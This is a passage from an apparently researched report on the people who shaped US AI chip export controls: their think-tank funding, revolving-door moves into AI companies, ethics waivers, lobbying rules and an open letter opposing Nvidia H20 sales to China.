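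The ban on AI chips went against what CSET's papers had advised. The authors who helped impose it may have changed their minds, or learned new things in government. They may also have been doing what Sullivan and Biden wanted.

### What Commerce and the White House disagreed about

The best-documented dispute between Commerce and the White House concerned the October 2023 revision of the original rules. Four former officials told The Wire China that officials argued for months over how powerful a chip had to be before the United States would block its sale to China. Commerce, under Gina Raimondo, proposed letting Nvidia sell a chip "basically equivalent" to its redesigned A800. The White House and the other three agencies, presumably Defense, Energy and State, rejected the idea. The A800 detail comes from one unnamed person, so it is less certain than the dispute itself.

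In a 2023 review, the House Foreign Affairs Committee, led by Republican Michael McCaul, accused BIS of too often putting the commercial interests of individual companies above national security. The dispute over the A800 seems to support this accusation.

But Raimondo also supported other, stricter measures in the same revision, including its wider geographic reach, and pushed the Dutch and Japanese governments hard to restrict their own companies. A person familiar with those talks said, "She was very willing to pressure them, threaten them." Her department seems to have wanted limits that left Nvidia some business in China and that foreign competitors couldn't undercut.

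People who had come from think tanks were on the winning side of this argument, but they didn't win it alone, since three departments with their own staff and views agreed with the White House.

### Who paid Ben Buchanan

In April 2026 the Washington Examiner published details from personnel documents released under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the documents, Matheny hired Buchanan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to help with AI policy. Georgetown University, CSET's home, kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the federal government reimbursed the university at the end of each month.

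If the government repaid Georgetown in full, taxpayers paid for the White House adviser, even though a foundation, Open Philanthropy, supplied almost all of CSET's money at the time.

Some of the criticism still holds. Matheny brought in Buchanan, a senior colleague from the centre he had just left, which depended on one foundation. The foundation's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was also a major investor in the first funding round of the AI company Anthropic, which raised $124 million in early 2021, around the time Matheny and Buchanan entered government. In 2025 Anthropic wrote to the Trump administration urging it to keep the export controls.

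Ted Cruz, a Republican senator from Texas, made the accusation in 2024, before the documents came out. In letters to federal agencies, he described "reasonable concerns that these influential AI fellows are shaping federal policy" to benefit their organisations' funders. He named Moskovitz and claimed that large AI companies were using the administration to pursue an anti-competitive agenda.

Matheny sent the Commerce Department his proposal on chipmaking equipment in January 2019, two years before Anthropic raised any money, so Moskovitz's stake in the company can't have been the reason for it. The anti-competitive charge also fits chip controls badly, since the American company that lost most from them was Nvidia. It may fit other parts of Biden's AI policy better, such as rules that small developers would find harder to meet than large ones.

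The stake could still have affected what the foundation supported after 2021. In 2025, Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that both Biden and Trump had used the Act to hire AI experts. The published documents don't contradict him, and the newspaper cautions that his ties to CSET don't show that its donors dictated his views. But his reply mostly concerns his compliance with the rules, and compliance doesn't answer Cruz's complaint that the rules let a funder's former grantees write policy.

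### Horizon's fellows

The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical knowledge as fellows in government offices and think tanks. The Washington Examiner counted nine of its fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Others went to the White House and the Departments of Defense and Commerce. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and RAND, a research organisation, have also taken fellows.

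Horizon gets some of its money from the same source as CSET. Open Philanthropy gave it $2.9 million to start, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon's co-founder and its senior director for programmes both used to work at CSET, and Matheny once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

Fifteen fellows are few compared with the 535 members of Congress and their staff, but some worked close to chip policy. One joined the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which oversees export controls, and Horizon's profile of her lists work "supporting export controls". Another spent the fellowship at BIS, studying how export controls might reduce risks from combining AI and biology. Both received offers to stay in government, so a fellowship's effect can last longer than its funding.

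Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, is the most suggestive case. While hosting a Horizon fellow, his office worked with Elizabeth Warren's on letters about Nvidia's dealings with China. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for top chips. His office didn't respond when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped with the bill. A senator who already wants tough China policy is more likely to want a fellow who understands chips, so the overlap would exist even if the fellow had no part in the bill.

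Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest and said the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress". This overstates the industry's role, since the donors named in the report are charitable foundations and a community fund, though Moskovitz was also an investor in an AI company.

Horizon says it takes no policy positions, doesn't screen fellows for their opinions and leaves their work entirely to the host office. A person close to the institute described a wide range of views among the fellows, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. Even so, such a programme can change what Congress works on, because an office that gains an expert on AI will probably do more on AI.

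### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Matheny took charge of RAND after he left the White House. In October 2023 he told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" due the following week, according to the Washington Examiner. The export controls were probably the October 2023 revision, and the executive action was presumably Biden's order on AI, which he signed on 30 October. Among other things, the order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model above a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

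Matheny had worked in that White House until the previous year and presumably knew whom to ask, so his remark is good evidence that RAND's work reached the people drafting the order. It does little to show whether the work changed what they wrote, so it doesn't support the newspaper's conclusion that RAND "significantly influenced" Biden's AI policy. Matheny was speaking to his own staff, and chief executives have reason to tell employees that their work matters. "Informed" could mean that RAND supplied the number in the threshold, or only that somebody at the White House read a paper.

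### Sacks and the offices that disappeared

During 2025 the Trump administration closed or shrank many of the offices that had run chip policy under Biden. After firing Feith, it shut his NSC directorate, which had played a key part in designing the chip controls. In July the State Department closed its office for emerging technology. BIS lost at least 30% of the staff who worked on export policy and licences, through resignations and the administration's cost-cutting. A former official told The Wire China that it was like "trying to build a nonproliferation regime with no physicists."

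A former State Department official said that decisions on AI moved to a few people in the White House and the Commerce Department, particularly David Sacks and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Sacks is a venture capitalist who co-founded Craft Ventures in 2017. Trump named him White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024, and he served as a special government employee while remaining a partner at Craft.

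The position gave Sacks no power to issue regulations, so his influence depended on his access to the president and on what he wrote or negotiated. He signed the introduction to the July 2025 AI Action Plan with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. He also campaigned against the diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department abandoned five days after one of his posts.

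The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of Sacks, gives the fullest list of his work in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The group credits him with negotiating a deal in May 2025 that let the United Arab Emirates buy 500,000 American AI chips, and calls him instrumental in the approval of chip sales to China. It adds that the Emirati deal came weeks after the controller of the country's sovereign wealth fund put $2 billion into World Liberty Financial, Trump's cryptocurrency company. That investment raises questions about Trump's finances more than Sacks's, and the timing alone doesn't show that it was made in exchange for the chips.

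The Action Plan is evidence that the arrival of investors in government did not simply lead to the removal of export controls. On paper, its approach to exports resembled Biden's. It proposed removing no existing controls and recommended new ones on components for chipmaking equipment. The administration loosened controls through separate decisions, some of them made after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, appealed directly to the president.

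### What Sacks owned and what the waivers covered

The complaint against Sacks concerns his own money, so it appears more serious than the one against Buchanan, which concerns his former employer's donor. Federal law makes it a crime for officials to take part in government matters that affect their own finances, unless they receive a waiver.

Sacks and Craft divested more than $200 million in cryptocurrency and related holdings after his appointment, at least $85 million of it his own, according to a government ethics memo reported in *U.S. crypto czar's $200 million portfolio held Bitcoin, Coinbase, and Robinhood* (Weiss, 2025). He kept some private stakes in cryptocurrency companies, worth less than 3.8% of his investment assets, according to a letter from Warren that the Senate Banking Committee published. Because Sacks is a billionaire, those stakes could still be worth tens of millions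 of dollars.

The White House ethics waiver issued to Sacks on 5 March 2025 covered "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", as quoted in The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. In ethics law, "particular matters of general applicability" means measures such as a regulation for a whole industry, rather than a contract or case with named parties. The waiver therefore let Sacks work on cryptocurrency rules but did not cover AI.

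By December 2025 Sacks had more than one waiver, and the debate had shifted to his AI investments. He had sold his holdings in Amazon, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, but he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the waivers a sham and compared them to "a presidential pardon in advance". Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars in promising ventures and that the job had cost him a lot of money. He also pointed out that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. Trump had fired that office's Senate-confirmed director a month before the March waiver, so its approval is less reassuring than usual.

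The figure of 400 also needs care. Almost any software company had some tie to AI by 2025, and most start-ups gain little or nothing when Nvidia sells chips to China. They have more to gain from light regulation at home, which Sacks also promoted. The Revolving Door Project alleges a closer link to chips through investments he held in the company that manufactures Nvidia's processors. It gives no amount, so it is hard to tell whether the stake could have mattered to someone so rich. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of Sacks's policies, said the conflicts bothered him less than Sacks's judgment.

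Members of Congress also questioned whether Sacks still qualified for the looser rules. On 17 September 2025, Warren and seven colleagues asked him how many days he had worked. They calculated that someone who had worked every business day since the inauguration would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July. Craft said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit. The limit averages two and a half days a week over a year, which is possible but tight for an official with that much influence. No public record of his days existed at the time, so outsiders could not check the claim.

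Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, according to the Reuters reporter Bose. She wrote that Sacks had "presided over a loosening" of limits on chip shipments to China. He then became co-chair, with Kratsios, of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) lists Huang, Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among the members. The Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 members as industry executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments.

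The council can only make recommendations, but Huang and Su now formally advise the president on technology while their companies seek licences to sell to China. In September 2026 CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described Sacks as a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the network that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

### Krishnan and the new AI czar

Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, was the other prominent investor in the White House. As senior policy adviser on AI, he spent 18 months helping to shape the administration's strategy, according to IANS's *Indian-American AI adviser Sriram Krishnan to leave White House* (2026). *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) names the AI Action Plan as Krishnan's main work. In June 2026, he announced that he would leave at the end of the month to start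 an outside institution for AI policy.

Congress and the press examined Sacks's holdings much more closely than Krishnan's, so there is little basis for judging whether Krishnan had a conflict of interest. His former firm had an interest in White House policy and lobbied for the executive order against state AI laws that Trump signed in December 2025. But as with Buchanan, a former employer's interest doesn't establish a personal one.

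For about eight months in 2026, Susie Wiles, then Trump's chief of staff, coordinated the departments that dealt with AI, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 4 October, Trump gave the title of AI czar to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* that Clayton leads a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, meant to coordinate the government's dealings with AI.

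Six weeks later BIS filed the remote-access rule. By then Sacks had been out of his White House post for almost eight months and Krishnan for more than four. Their departures may not explain the tighter policy, because Trump halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, when both men were in the White House, and the government kept approving chip sales to Chinese companies after Sacks left.

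## Where officials went after leaving government

Many of the officials who had written or run the chip controls left government during 2025, before Sacks and Krishnan did. The best-known of them still work on the subject, now for think tanks, universities, consultancies and AI companies.

### What the government lost in 2025

New presidents replace their predecessors' appointees, so Chhabra, Buchanan and Khan would have left in January 2025 anyway. But the Trump administration also lost people it could have kept.

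Trump fired David Feith after a meeting with the far-right activist Laura Loomer, according to The Wire China, and a supply chain security team replaced the National Security Council directorate he had run. When the State Department closed its emerging technology office, it fired the career officials and reassigned the diplomats. A spokesperson said this had streamlined decisions "without compromising core capabilities". A former official said even Trump's own appointees there were "apoplectic".

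BIS had lost at least 30% of its policy and licensing staff, and those who stayed seem to have had less influence. Three people told the magazine that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau, had limited access to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Other officials wrote the 2025 restrictions on chip design software without BIS staff. The administration's proposed budget would have raised BIS's funding by 59%, however, so it wasn't simply running the bureau down.

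The Pentagon temporarily closed its Office of Net Assessment, which studied long-term military competition. James Baker, who had led it for ten years, joined Anthropic in May 2026 to study AI's effects on American institutions and on competition with China, according to Defense One's *Former head of 'Pentagon's think tank' joins Anthropic* (2026).

Losing specialists harms chip controls more than most rules, because the products keep changing and someone has to keep updating the limits. Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden and left the State Department in 2025, made this point in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. He said officials talk about keeping technical experts, but "those people are leaving".

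One gap in the rules may be an example. The 2022 controls covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved that restriction into the diffusion rule, and in May the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule without replacing it. For about a year, subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy servers full of Blackwell chips, Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in *AI and the American Dream*. BIS closed the gap with guidance issued on 31 May 2026.

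Nobody has shown that the departures caused the mistake, and a fully staffed office can make one too, though a directorate full of specialists might have noticed it sooner. Feith also complained that BIS was blacklisting fewer foreign companies in 2026 than in any year of the past decade. Short staffing could explain that, but so could the administration's wish to avoid a fight with Beijing, which had already led it to shelve a rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

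Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) found that by June 2026 influence over AI policy was passing from Sacks and Krishnan to a broader group, with Lutnick listed first.

### Where the people behind the controls work now

| Person | Work in government | Main job afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra | Ran technology policy at the National Security Council under Biden | Head of national security policy at Anthropic |
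| Ben Buchanan | Biden's special adviser on AI | Professor at Johns Hopkins University |
| Saif Khan | National Security Council, then Commerce Department, under Biden | Fellow at the Institute for Progress |
| Chris McGuire | National Security Council, then State Department | Senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations |
| David Feith | Ran technology policy at the National Security Council under Trump | Senior fellow at the Hudson Institute |
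| Liza Tobin | China director at the National Security Council under Trump and Biden | Managing director at Garnaut Global, a consultancy |
| Jason Matheny | White House technology posts under Biden | President of RAND |

Chhabra made the clearest move from regulator to company. Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra* credits him with leading US policy on export controls, and he now runs national security policy at Anthropic. He co-wrote reports calling for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment before he entered government in 2021, years before he joined Anthropic, so the job can't explain his opinion. But that opinion now has the backing of a company that gains when Chinese competitors are short of chips.

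Tarun Chhabra, who works at Anthropic, is also a visiting fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gives only the Hoover title in the heading of its *Tarun Chhabra Bio* (2026) but discloses the Anthropic job in the first sentence. A news report that copied the heading would leave out that job.

Buchanan's tie to Anthropic is looser. Albergotti (2025), in *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*, described him as an adviser working on safety and other issues. His main job is at Johns Hopkins, and his biography for a January 2026 event at Harvard (Berkman Klein Center, *Ben Buchanan*) doesn't mention Anthropic. He may have stopped advising the company by then, or the biography may have omitted the role for brevity.

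The Biden alumni do not seem to have won Anthropic any goodwill in Washington at first. A person familiar with a White House meeting in spring 2025 told Albergotti that officials there complained about the company's hiring of Chhabra and Elizabeth Kelly, another former Biden official. The same person said Buchanan had opposed the administration's chip deal with the Gulf states.

Khan worked at the National Security Council and then as the commerce secretary's principal adviser on AI before leaving the Biden administration, and he has also advised the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, according to Institute for Progress' *Saif Khan*. Institute for Progress' *Team* still listed him in June 2026, alongside Tim Fist and Tao Burga, who co-wrote several of the CNAS papers on chip security.

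McGuire joined a think tank only after a long government career, which complicates the idea that think tanks sent their people into government and took them back. He was a career official for more than a decade, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) profile *Chris McGuire*. He started at the State Department, working on nuclear arms control, then spent years on loan to other bodies. *CFR Welcomes Chris McGuire as Senior Fellow for China and Emerging Technologies* announced his appointment in late 2025.

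He has since become one of the most quoted people on the subject, giving interviews that a serving civil servant could hardly have given. The Council on Foreign Relations lists seven news outlets that featured him between 17 and 19 November 2026, just after BIS filed the remote-access rule.

Tobin told The Wire China in 2025 that the H20 deal gave China a bridge to making its own advanced chips. Consultancies like hers seldom name their clients, so it is hard to know who pays for their work.

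Khan, McGuire and Feith all worked in the same National Security Council directorate, Feith under Trump and the other two under Biden. In his June 2026 testimony, Feith relied on McGuire's work for figures on the gap between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips, and on a study Khan co-wrote for the number of chips Huawei could make. The figures may well be right, but a senator who heard from all three might think the views came from three separate institutions rather than from former members of one office.

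### Anthropic's trustees

Several people from the same circle have served on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small independent body that can eventually choose a majority of the company's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* named Matheny among its first five members in 2023, while he was running RAND. He resigned that December to prevent conflicts of interest with RAND's policy work, according to a company statement quoted in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. RAND's *Leadership* still listed him as president and chief executive in July 2026.

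Matheny was a trustee in October 2023, when he told RAND's staff that their work had informed federal policy. That overlap is a better reason for concern than his time at CSET, which ended before the Trust began. The overlap lasted only a few months, and he ended it himself. Paul Christiano, another of the first trustees, left in April 2024 to lead AI safety work at the government's new AI Safety Institute.

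The more current case is Richard Fontaine, the chief executive of CNAS, who has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Anthropic announced that he joined the Trust with no financial stake in the company. When it later announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman, Anthropic said that trustees hold no equity and are paid only for their time.

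This removes the simplest kind of conflict, in which a think tank head grows richer when the policy changes. A subtler one remains, because CNAS's argument from the chip shortage favours American buyers such as Anthropic, which needs a great many chips. But CNAS supported chip controls before Fontaine became a trustee, so his appointment doesn't explain its position.

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who served under three presidents, became an Anthropic trustee in January 2026, a role that involved overseeing the company's leaders (Anthropic, 2026). He also chaired the board of the Hewlett Foundation, one of CSET's smaller funders. By August he had become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, responsible for its relations with governments, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic names global affairs chief to lead AI diplomacy*.

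### Former officials on the chipmakers' side

Journalists and watchdog groups have paid far less attention to former officials who work for chipmakers, so the public record on them is thin. Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the three largest American makers of chip equipment, hired the consulting firm of Bruce Mehlman, an assistant secretary of commerce under George W. Bush, to argue against restrictions on their sales.

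Law firms are probably the more important destination, because exporters need help with licences and compliance. Thea Kendler, who ran export administration at BIS under Biden, joined Mayer Brown in 2025, and Matt Axelrod, who ran enforcement, joined Gibson Dunn the same year. Kevin Wolf, who held Kendler's post under Barack Obama, is a partner at Akin and has also been a fellow at CSET, so working at a law firm doesn't reliably show which side of the debate someone is on.

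These firms rarely say which exporters they advise. Readers can easily look up Chhabra's employer, but they cannot find out whether a former BIS official helped a chipmaker apply for a licence last month. The Wire China identified Kendler and Axelrod only by their old titles, which is normal in journalism but also doesn't tell readers which exporters, if any, they advise.

No comparable list of former officials at Nvidia or AMD exists, which is weak evidence that they hire few. Nvidia may need them less than other companies do, since its chief executive can speak to the president directly.

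### What the Revolving Door Project counted

The largest count of moves from government to the AI industry is *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026), first published on 3 August by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. The group found more than 100 senior Biden officials who had gone to work for the industry or joined its boards. Its follow-up, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), counts 22 at OpenAI, 14 at Anthropic, nine at Meta and three at Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts. More than half of the officials went elsewhere.

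The group's staff searched for former officials who already worked at AI companies, then checked their careers against professional biographies and government records. The resulting list of names cannot show what share of senior Biden officials joined AI companies. Measuring that share would require tracing everyone who held a senior post under Biden, including those who went to banks, hospitals and universities.

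A president fills roughly 4,000 political posts, so a hundred people would equal 2.5% of that number. The percentage is only a rough guide to scale, because the tracker also includes senior staff who weren't political appointees, and more than one person may hold a post over four years. It doesn't show whether AI companies hire more former officials than other industries do, or more than they did after earlier presidencies.

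The group also defined the industry broadly, including venture capital firms that invest prominently in AI start-ups and consultancies with AI clients. Many of the people it names have nothing to do with compute, such as a former State Department official who manages a child safety project at Meta. The two with the closest connection to chips are Morgan Dwyer and Benjamin Schwartz, who are now at OpenAI. They came from the Commerce Department office that funded American chip factories, which is a different job from deciding who may buy the chips.

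The group wants the next Democratic president not to hire these people, and it tracked only Biden's officials. Someone who read only the tracker would think that it was mainly Democrats who made these moves. The tracker leaves out Chris Liddell, deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, whom Anthropic put on its board, and former Republican senator Roy Blunt, one of eleven former senators and senior officials on a council that Anthropic (2025) set up to advise on its government work.

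### Contacts or expertise

Companies might hire former officials for whom they know or for what they know. Two studies of American lobbyists tried to separate these.

In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen used disclosure reports from 1998 to 2008 to study former congressional staff who had become lobbyists. They measured how these lobbyists' revenue changed when the senator they had once worked for left office. The lobbyists still knew as much about policy, so any sudden drop should reflect the lost contact. Revenue fell immediately by 24%, or roughly $180,000 a year, and didn't recover. The drop was larger when the departing senator was senior or sat on a powerful committee.

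*Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?* (Marianne Bertrand, Matilde Bombardini and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used lobbying records from 1999 to 2008 and treated a lobbyist's campaign donations to a politician as a sign of a connection. When a politician moved to a new committee, connected lobbyists tended to start working on that committee's subjects, which a pure specialist wouldn't do. The paper also found a group of experts whom politicians of the opposing party listened to, but connections brought lobbyists a more consistent pay premium than expertise did.

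Anthropic seems to have hired Chhabra at an odd time, because most of his executive branch contacts had just lost their jobs and their replacements resented the hire. The company was probably paying for his knowledge of chips and China, or for contacts that outlasted the administration, such as those in Congress and allied governments. It may also have expected him to be useful under the next Democratic president, as the Revolving Door Project suspects.

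The two studies cover registered lobbyists who mostly dealt with Congress, and measure what clients paid rather than whether any law changed. That measure doesn't apply to think tank fellows, who don't bill individual clients. McGuire and Khan are more like the experts in the second study, and people in both parties quote them, but no one has run a similar test on them.

### The limits on lobbying after government

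Federal law restricts former officials mainly by limiting whom they may contact on someone else's behalf. The restrictions depend on seniority and on what the person worked on in government.

| Who | What they may not do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who worked substantially on a matter with named parties, such as a contract or licence | Try to influence the government on that matter for someone else | For life |
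| Anyone who had such a matter under their authority in their last year | The same | Two years |
| Senior officials | Lobby their former department | One year |
| Cabinet secretaries and the most senior White House staff | Lobby their former department or top officials anywhere in the executive branch | Two years |

The lifetime ban covers only matters with named parties, such as an application by Nvidia to sell H200s to a Chinese company. It does not stop an official who wrote the October 2022 rule from lobbying to change it, because a regulation that sets the performance limit for every chip on the market has no named parties. The shorter bans do apply, but the one-year limit for Chhabra, who left in January 2025, had expired by early 2026.

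Officials who leave the executive branch may lobby Congress immediately. They may also advise a company on what to say and whom to approach, as long as someone else contacts the government. For a year after leaving, however, senior officials may not advise foreign governments on influencing American decisions. Former officials may also publish papers, give interviews, state their own views and testify under oath, which is most of what a think tank fellow does.

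Public registers omit much of the remaining activity. An employee generally has to register as a lobbyist only after making more than one lobbying contact for a client and spending at least a fifth of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. A head of policy who spends most of the week on strategy can stay below that threshold.

Biden tried to narrow the gap with an ethics pledge for his appointees. It extended the limit from one year to two and barred them, for a year, from helping others make contacts they couldn't make themselves. Trump revoked the order behind the pledge on his first day back in office.

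### Britain and France

British politicians have made similar moves, mostly to AI companies. George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer until 2016, joined OpenAI to run its work with national governments on data centres and other AI infrastructure. Liam Booth-Smith, who was chief of staff to the former prime minister Rishi Sunak, leads external affairs at Anthropic. Sunak advises Anthropic and Microsoft, according to City AM's *Why Westminster's finest keep ending up on Big Tech's payroll*.

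Nick Clegg, once deputy prime minister and later Meta's head of global affairs, has the most direct link to compute. He joined the board of Nscale, a British company that rents out AI computing power and has a $14 billion contract to build a data centre for Microsoft in Texas.

Britain's Advisory Committee on Business Appointments told Sunak and Booth-Smith not to lobby the government for two years, compared with the one-year limit for most senior American officials. But the committee could not punish anyone who ignored its advice, and the government abolished it in October 2025 and split its work between two other bodies. No limit applied to Osborne because he had been out of office for nearly a decade. City AM's writer thought the companies wanted both access and people who understood how the civil service thinks about AI.

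Cédric O, France's junior minister for digital affairs until 2022, became an adviser to Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, when it started in 2023. He spoke for the company while owning shares in it, which French press reports that December valued at about €23 million. He had bought them for about €176. France's ethics authority had barred him for three years from lobbying the ministers and officials he had worked with.

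In September 2023, though, the French government appointed O to its advisory committee on generative AI, along with Mistral's chief executive. O campaigned publicly against strict rules on general-purpose models in the European Union's AI Act, and that November France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding obligations on such models. The government had its own reasons to protect a national champion, so O may have had little influence. The final Act still placed extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the compute threshold in Biden's executive order.

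## Open letters, endorsements, testimony and public comments

David Feith signed a public letter against chip sales to China within four months of losing his White House job and testified to the Senate on the same subject the following year. Researchers, advocacy groups and companies also sign public letters and testify, and anyone can submit comments to an agency on a proposed regulation.

Members of Congress pay attention to endorsements partly because they are short of staff. The House had 7,703 professional staff in 2015, down from 11,537 thirty years earlier, while each member represented about 200,000 more people (Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig, *Cue-Taking in Congress*, 2019). A member with no time to read a bill can learn from an endorsement who wants it to pass. A respected group's support also gives the member political cover, because critics will find it harder to call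 the bill reckless. The group usually supplies facts and quotations too, which staff can put straight into a speech. Regulators need the evidence more than the political cover, because opponents can challenge most federal rules in court and the agency then has to show its reasons.

### What endorsements do for a bill

Box-Steffensmeier, Christenson and Craig tested how much endorsements matter by studying "Dear Colleague" letters, which House members send each other, most often to ask others to formally add their names to a bill as cosponsors. They collected 93,967 of these letters from 1999 to 2010 and matched them to 6,633 bills. For 27% of the bills, at least one letter named a supporting interest group. Other members can learn something from an endorsement because a sponsor's staff have to find a group, show it the text and often change the text to suit it.

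To measure how well connected each group was, the researchers looked at which groups had signed the same briefs to the Supreme Court. They gave each group *i* a score *x*, defined by

λxᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is 1 if groups *i* and *j* have signed a brief together and 0 if they haven't, and λ is a constant. A group therefore scores highly if the groups it works with also score highly. The researchers then rescaled the scores to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For each bill they recorded the score of its best-connected endorser and the total number of endorsers.

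A typical bill whose endorsers had no connections was predicted to attract 33 cosponsors. Adding one endorsement from a group as well connected as the Anti-Defamation League raised the prediction to 38, and adding one from a group like Planned Parenthood raised it to 51. Without such a group, a sponsor would need 61 ordinary endorsers to reach 51. A congressional aide told the researchers that backing from an industry was "the easiest way to get cosponsors".

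Connections mattered much less at later stages, where a well-connected endorser made no detectable difference to whether a bill got through committee or passed the House. The number of endorsers predicted passage only weakly. A bill with no endorsers had a 9% chance of passing, and the study's coefficient implies about 10% for a bill with ten.

Bills may attract endorsers because they are already popular. The study adjusted for the sponsor's party, seniority and committee, and for prominent bills, but that can't rule this out. Oddly, its measure of connections gives the US Chamber of Commerce, one of the best-known lobbying groups in Washington, about the same score as a group that never signed a brief with anyone. Several groups that now back chip bills also didn't exist in 2010. The study is good evidence that endorsements help most at the start, when members know least about a bill, but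 weaker evidence about how much any particular group's endorsement helps.

### The letter against H20 sales

In July 2025 the Trump administration said it would let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China. Twenty people wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick two weeks later, on 28 July, asking him to reverse the decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI policy, organised the letter. Its president, Brad Carson, is a former under secretary of the Army.

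| How the letter identifies them | Signatories |
|---|---|
| By a former government post | Stewart Baker, Diana Banks Thompson, David Feith, Peter Mattis, Morgan Plummer, Matt Pottinger, Satya Thallam, Lloyd Thrall, Liza Tobin (also listed under CNAS) |
| By a think tank or advocacy group | Brad Carson (Americans for Responsible Innovation), Oren Cass (American Compass), Michael A. Brown (ITIF), Tim Fist (Institute for Progress), Samuel Hammond (Foundation for American Innovation), Mark Montgomery and Craig Singleton (Foundation for Defense of Democracies), Michael Sobolik (Hudson Institute) |
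| By a business or journal | Kyle Bass (Hayman Capital Management), Julius Krein (*American Affairs*), James Mulvenon (Pamir Consulting) |

Between them, they had served every president since George W. Bush. Baker worked in Bush's Department of Homeland Security, and Thompson in Barack Obama's Defense Department. Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, Tobin worked for Trump and Biden, and Feith worked for Trump in both terms.

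The 20 signatories included an investor and a magazine editor, though Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers, Former Officials Call on Trump to Reverse Decision* described them as "more than 20 former national security officials".

Brown's signature is the surprising one, because ITIF had criticised the H20 restriction that year. He presumably signed for himself, but the letter lacks the usual note that affiliations are for identification only, so a reader could easily have counted ITIF as a supporter.

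The signatories argued that the H20 was a powerful chip, contrary to David Sacks, who had called it "heavily deprecated". They wrote that it ran trained models better than the H100, which Washington already kept out of China. Their main technical evidence came from *The H20 Problem*, an Institute for Progress paper. It was a reasonable source, but Lutnick would have had to read the footnotes to learn that Fist, one of the signatories, had co-written it.

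They also argued that each H20 used components and factory capacity that could have gone to chips for American companies. They wrote that Chinese firms had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s. This is a good argument about chips Nvidia had yet to make, but it doesn't apply to the H20s already in stock.

The military argument was that Beijing quickly adapts commercial technology for its armed forces, so chips sold to a company like Tencent would end up helping the Chinese military. The letter quotes the State Department as saying that DeepSeek had willingly supported Chinese military and intelligence operations. The footnote cites a Reuters story whose headline attributes the claim to a "US official", which is weaker evidence than a published finding.

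The signatories also warned that giving way on the H20 would encourage Beijing to ask for more. That warning seems fairly accurate in hindsight, since Trump approved the stronger H200 in December, although Nvidia also wanted the sale. None of their arguments concerned accidents or loss of control of AI.

Five Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Lutnick at about the same time, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, led another letter. Nvidia called the criticism "misguided", according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers, former officials press Commerce over NVIDIA's chip sales to China*. The Commerce Department didn't respond when Export Compliance Daily asked about the letters, and the administration kept its policy.

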